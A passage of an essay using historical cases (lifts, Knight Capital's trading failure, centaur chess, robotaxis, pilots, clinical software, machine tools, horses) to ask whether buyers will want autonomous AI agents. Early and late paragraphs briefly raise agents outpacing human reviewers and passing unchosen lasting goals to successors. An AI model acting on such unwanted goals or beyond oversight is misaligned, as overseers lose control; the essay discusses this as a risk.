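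Programmers run AI companies and need help with programming, so they might have built coding agents first even if other customers had wanted something else. The laboratories' choices are therefore weaker evidence of what buyers want. Their own need for agents also strengthens the forecast that somebody will build better ones, since a developer can profit from an agent that no customer has asked for.

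Human attention limits how much research the agents can do. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even employees outside technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, and managers now give more weight to judgement when they hire.

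Anthropic wants to go much further, and Franzen describes a plan for millions of copies of Claude to work at once on assignments that last for weeks. According to the filing, human reviewers may be unable to keep up. A laboratory has especially little reason to want these agents to have lasting goals, because an agent that helps train its successor could pass on a goal that nobody chose.

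## What earlier technologies show

Firms have bought AI agents in large numbers for only a short time, so sales figures can't show whether the people who check the agents' work will keep their jobs. Older machines have longer histories, and it helps to compare them by how much speed mattered, how easily someone could check the results, who bore the losses from failure, and whether law or custom kept a person checking the work.

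### Lifts

In May 1925, engineers at the lift manufacturer Otis applied for a patent on a fully automatic system that passengers controlled with buttons, according to the historian Lee Gray's *The History of Operatorless Elevators* in Elevator World. The system sent only one car to each call and started more cars as demand rose. But a design the same engineers had filed three months earlier kept an operator and a panel full of switches. Gray attributes this to reluctance to remove operators from large buildings.

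The number of lift operators kept rising for decades. According to the U.S. Census Bureau, it rose from 68,000 in 1930 to 97,000 in 1950 in the United States, then fell to 77,000 in 1960 and 37,000 in 1970. Some buildings had "dual control", which Gray says used operators only at rush hours. In 1953 a Chicago union of 4,000 operators and starters campaigned against automatic lifts on safety grounds, according to Pessimists Archive. Many passengers struggled without an operator, so manufacturers added recorded voices (Elevator World's *Talking Elevators*).

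Gizmodo dates the end of the elevator operator's job to a 1945 strike that kept 1.5 million New York office workers from their desks. The census figures contradict this, although the strike may have made building owners more eager to do without operators.

The Empire State Building shows how long the change to automatic lifts could take. In 1931 Popular Science described its 58 lifts as electrical robots, but in 1963 the building still had 100 operators. The plan then was to spend $2 million on automatic lifts and recover the money within five years by dismissing 65 operators, according to Realtime1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963), a reprinted news report. Recovering the money in exactly five years would require saving about $6,150 a year for each operator dismissed.

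In the automation of lifts, wages mattered much more than speed. Passengers could easily tell whether the lift had reached the right floor, and the owner had to answer to tenants if it hadn't. Custom was the main reason operators stayed, and it delayed their removal by about a generation.

The economist James Bessen found that automation had eliminated only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 census, lift operator, according to the World Economic Forum's *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated* (2017). Most jobs include a wider mix of tasks than operating a lift.

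### High-frequency trading

In high-frequency trading, computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, so the business would be impossible if a person had to approve each order. Markets Media reports that high-frequency trading firms and other non-bank market makers accounted for close to 45 per cent of US share trading in 2025.

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after about 45 minutes of faulty trading. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US markets regulator, explains how it happened:

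1. Knight's software divided customers' orders into smaller ones. An old function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was complete.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the old function.
3. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven servers but missed the eighth. Nobody checked.
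4. The new software reused a signal that had once switched on the old function. On the eighth server, the signal started the old function again, which now had no way to stop.

The server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but staff did not generally read such messages. The main risk monitor issued no automatic alerts, and whoever watched it had to remember the trading limits. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven working servers, but this made the problem worse.

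Knight bore most of the cost, but its trades also moved prices, so some other investors paid more or received less than they should have. The SEC also fined Knight $12 million in its first case under a 2010 rule on access to markets. The rule allows software to trade without a person approving each trade, but it requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits.

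The faulty software was a fixed program with no training on outcomes and no lasting goal, but it had enough speed and access to cause the loss.

### Chess

People remained useful in computer chess for about a decade after computers could beat the world champion. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which players consult a program during the game (*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026)). Eight "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008 admitted people, programs and teams of both. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that teams consistently came first, although programs were already superhuman.

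Human-computer chess teams may have had a smaller advantage over computers playing alone than the results suggest. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Kenneth Regan reanalysed the games with a stronger program. The teams chose that program's preferred move more often than computers alone did, but did no better on measures of average error.

Players said it helped to know when to trust their program. Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated this skill with two programs, one trained to imitate people and the other by playing against itself. When the two disagreed, a "manager" chose between their moves. With a win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5, the programs averaged 0.40 and 0.35 per game alone. A manager trained on the results of games raised the average to 0.54, compared with 0.50 for a strong chess program in the same role.

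When one program became much stronger than its partner, the advantage disappeared, and neither manager did better than the stronger program alone. A third manager, which could simulate how the game would continue, still gained from some of the weaker program's moves, which the other two failed to identify as useful. By 2024 a program was choosing between chess engines without a person involved, according to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024).

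Correspondence players, who may consult programs and have days to choose each move, kept their advantage longer. Edwards (2023), who won the 32nd world championship, describes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* finding winning moves that the engines of the time had missed, but writes that neural-network engines have made such wins very difficult. In the next final, which ended in August 2025, 126 of the 136 games were draws. The other ten were wins awarded because a player had died, and ten players shared the title (Tani, 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). Perfect play probably leads to a draw, so there may be little left for people or better programs to add.

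It was easy to hand chess moves over to computers because a mistake loses only the game. Audiences want to see people play each other, so ordinary tournaments ban computer help. Grandmasters therefore still have careers as competitors, although they no longer improve a computer's moves.

### Driverless taxis

In 2011, Karnofsky gave the example of a car connected to a route planner, and such cars are now a commercial service. Waymo offered driverless rides to the public in 14 US cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 Waymo cars in San Francisco and 900 in Los Angeles. The ten largest fleets total at least 3,600 cars.

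Waymo completed 1,528,823 rides in California that month, or about 51,000 a day (Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). It had at least 2,100 cars in the state, so each car averaged at most about 24 rides a day. The cars drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger, so removing the driver has not made the service efficient in every respect. Those empty miles also add to congestion for other road users.

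As with lifts, a driverless taxi saves mainly on wages, since it has to travel at much the same speed as other cars. Its safety is far harder to check, because a passenger can judge one journey but learns almost nothing about the risk of a fatal crash. About 1.1 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. In a 2016 report for the RAND research institute, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate was lower.

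A developer can lose heavily when its system fails. In October 2023 a car belonging to Cruise, Waymo's main rival, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion. Regulators could take away the whole business, which gives a developer a much stronger incentive to prevent failures than having to compensate one victim. But they didn't require a driver in every car, and Waymo keeps only remote staff, who help when a car sends a request.

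### Airline pilots

Pilots have used automatic controls for more than a century. Lawrence Sperry demonstrated an autopilot near Paris in 1914 by flying with his hands off the controls, and in 1965 a British airliner carrying passengers landed automatically in London. Airlines gradually removed navigators, radio operators and flight engineers from the cockpit, but they have kept two pilots. US law requires at least two on airline flights. In 2025 the European Union's aviation safety agency concluded that leaving one pilot alone at the controls during the cruise could not yet be shown to be as safe as having two there.

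Airlines would take a large risk for little gain if they removed a pilot. Suppose a pilot costs $300 per flight hour and the aircraft carries 150 people. Removing one pilot saves $2 per passenger per hour. If a crash costs the airline $500 million, one additional crash in about 1.7 million flight hours would cancel the saving. To show with 95 per cent confidence that crashes were rarer than that, the airline would need about 5 million flight hours without one.

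The pilots' contribution to safety is less clear. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* observes that human error now causes most airline accidents and questions whether pilots make flights safer overall. But accident records leave out most of the flights that pilots save. Two events in 2009 show that pilots can either cause deaths or prevent them. On an Air France flight over the Atlantic, ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled the aircraft, killing all 228 people aboard. In New York, birds disabled both engines of a US Airways aircraft, and its pilots landed on the Hudson River with no deaths.

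Both accidents began with conditions outside the automatic system's normal operation. An airline that keeps pilots to handle such conditions also has to keep them practised, which becomes harder as the system does more of the ordinary flying.

### Clinical decision software

Medical software gave good advice long before hospitals let it act. In a 1972 study of 304 patients with abdominal pain in Leeds, Timothy de Dombal and colleagues found that a computer diagnosed 91.8 per cent of cases correctly, while the most senior doctors diagnosed 79.6 per cent correctly. MYCIN, a Stanford program, never entered routine use, although it scored higher than Stanford faculty members in a 1979 test on ten meningitis cases. Specialists judged 65 per cent of its recommended treatments acceptable, compared with between 42.5 and 62.5 per cent for the faculty members.

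A diagnostic program that scored well on selected cases still could not replace a doctor. Somebody had to examine the patient and enter the findings, and doctors remained responsible for the treatment. A wrong diagnosis could also take weeks to become apparent. Doctors often ignore software even when it is part of their normal work. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49 to 96 per cent of drug safety alerts, many of which were of little use.

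US law gives developers a reason to build tools that advise health professionals rather than decide for them. Since 2016, some of this advisory software has been exempt from regulation as a medical device if the professional can independently review the basis for its advice. Software that makes the decision alone does not qualify for the exemption.

The exemption has not ruled out autonomous diagnosis. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a specialist. The task is narrow, and a positive result leads to an examination by a doctor. Autonomy became acceptable in this case when the developer, rather than the doctor, accepted liability for the system's diagnoses.

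The law usually requires a human in the same jobs where failure does serious harm, such as flying planes and treating patients, so history can't show how much each factor matters. Legislators require human pilots and doctors partly because mistakes can kill people who have no practical way to check the work.

### Machine tools

Efficiency does not always decide which kind of automation an industry adopts. In *Forces of Production* (1984), the historian David Noble compared two ways of automating metal-cutting machines. With record-playback, which General Electric developed in the late 1940s, a skilled machinist made the first part while the machine recorded the movements on tape, then the machine replayed the tape to make more. With numerical control, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology demonstrated in 1952, a programmer worked out the movements from a drawing, usually in an office.

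Noble argued that numerical control prevailed over record-playback partly because managers wanted to take control of production away from machinists. The US Air Force also paid for its development and bought machines for its contractors, which created a market before ordinary manufacturers would have. In his account, record-playback would have worked for many factories and been cheaper, but it left workers with more power than managers wanted.

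Critics answer that the technical differences between numerical control and recording mattered. Numerical control could cut complicated aircraft parts that no machinist could make accurately by hand. Programmers could also change a design without making another first part. A recording preserved the machinist's mistakes. Later research also gave less support to the fear that managers would use the machines to reduce the skill the work required. The labour economist Jeffrey Keefe found in 1991 that numerical control had done little to reduce the average skill required in machining.

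Noble's evidence is stronger on the motives of managers and the military than on whether record-playback could have served the whole industry. A factory owner could measure finished parts under either record-playback or numerical control and bore much of the cost of bad ones, so neither ease of checking nor liability explains the choice between the two systems.

Both machines could repeat a job without someone approving each movement. The dispute was about who wrote the instructions. Similarly, a firm today might prefer an AI agent to an assistant, even at the same cost, because it wants to depend less on particular employees.

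### Horses and engines

A horse comes closer than any of these machines to having lasting goals. It wants food, rest and safety whatever its owner wants, and it may bolt when frightened. Its autonomy can also be useful, since a horse on a milk round could learn to walk to the next house while the milkman made a delivery, which a motor van could not do.

People replaced horses, which are partly autonomous, with engines that needed a person to direct them continuously. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from 26.4 million in 1919 to 19.5 million in 1929, and to about 3 million by 1960.

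The switch from horses to tractors is weak evidence that buyers prefer tools, because tractors had other large advantages. They could pull harder for longer and didn't need feeding when idle, which freed land that farmers had used to grow feed. Farmers might have switched even if horses had obeyed perfectly.

The horse is better evidence about lasting goals. Owners valued a horse's ability to avoid a ditch or remember a route, but they spent money on training, harnesses and blinkers to stop its own aims, such as going home early, from interfering with its work. Driverless vehicles now restore some of the autonomy that drivers lost with the horse, without the horse's hunger or fear. The whole sequence suggests that buyers want power they can direct, and that they will pay for autonomy when it makes that power easier to direct.

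### Technologies that societies declined to pursue

Some technologies have remained unused or restricted despite large possible benefits. Grace's research group, AI Impacts, studies these cases to test the belief that competition makes any valuable technology inevitable. Grace's examples in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) include nuclear power, human cloning, genetic modification and geoengineering, which would cool the planet, for example by releasing reflective particles into the upper atmosphere.

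One of the clearest examples is a vaccine against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. An FDA rule prevented human trials in the United States from the 1970s until the 2000s, after an earlier experiment had raised safety concerns. Nobody knows whether a vaccine would have worked, or how many of those deaths it would have prevented, but the possible benefit was very large.

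Other cases show that such restraint can be temporary or confined to one country. Biologists paused some genetic engineering experiments in 1974 but resumed them under safety rules within a few years. The United States began building few new nuclear plants after the 1970s, while France came to generate most of its electricity from nuclear power.

AI agents will probably be harder to forgo than most of these technologies. No company can charge the whole world for a cooler climate, but an agent's owner keeps much of the money it saves on wages. Nuclear plants are large and easy to find, whereas anyone with a capable model can run the software that turns it into an agent. The historical cases show that people do not always build what would benefit them, but they give less reason to expect restraint with agents. Restrictions on specific uses, or on training the most capable models in large data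 centres, have closer precedents.

### Where the analogies fail

Each of the machines above could do only a narrow range of tasks. An automatic lift replaced its operator but could not do the operator's next job, and a chess program could not fly an aircraft. A system that learns many kinds of work could affect several occupations before workers had time to move between them.

The older machines also spread slowly because owners had to buy and install each one. The Empire State Building's conversion cost about $34,000 per lift. Copying an AI model costs almost nothing, though running each copy still costs money. Copying a model also copies its faults. Only one of Knight's eight servers was faulty, but a mistake learned in training can appear in every copy of a model.

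These machines also did not help design their successors. Machine tools cut the parts for later machine tools, but people designed the later tools. If agents speed up the research that produces better agents, developers may have much less time to learn from accidents than the makers of lifts and aircraft had.

History is least useful for understanding lasting goals that arise by accident. Horses already had aims, which their owners knew from long experience, and lifts and trading programs had no aims that could develop during use. These cases help show what buyers want, but they can't show whether training a system on outcomes will give it goals that its buyers don't want.

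The table compares all eight cases on the four questions.

| Technology | Importance of speed | Ease of checking | Who mainly paid for failure | Law or custom | Role left for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts | Low | Easy | Building owners | Custom protected operators for decades | Maintenance |
| High-frequency trading | Very high | Possible only after trades | Trading firms | Law requires automatic limits | Setting limits and monitoring |
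| Chess | Moderate | Easy for results, hard for moves | Players | Rules protect human contests | Playing other people |
| Driverless taxis | Low | Needs many millions of miles | Developers and crash victims | Permits, but no driver required | Remote help |
| Airliners | High in some emergencies | Needs millions of flight hours | Passengers, crews and airlines | Law requires two pilots | Supervising and taking over |
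| Clinical software | Usually low | Often slow | Patients, doctors and hospitals | Law favours advice | Most decisions |
| Machine tools | Moderate | Easy; measure the part | Factory owners | Managers and the military favoured numerical control | Programming and supervision |
| Horses and engines | High | Easy | Owners and people nearby | Little protection for horses | Driving |
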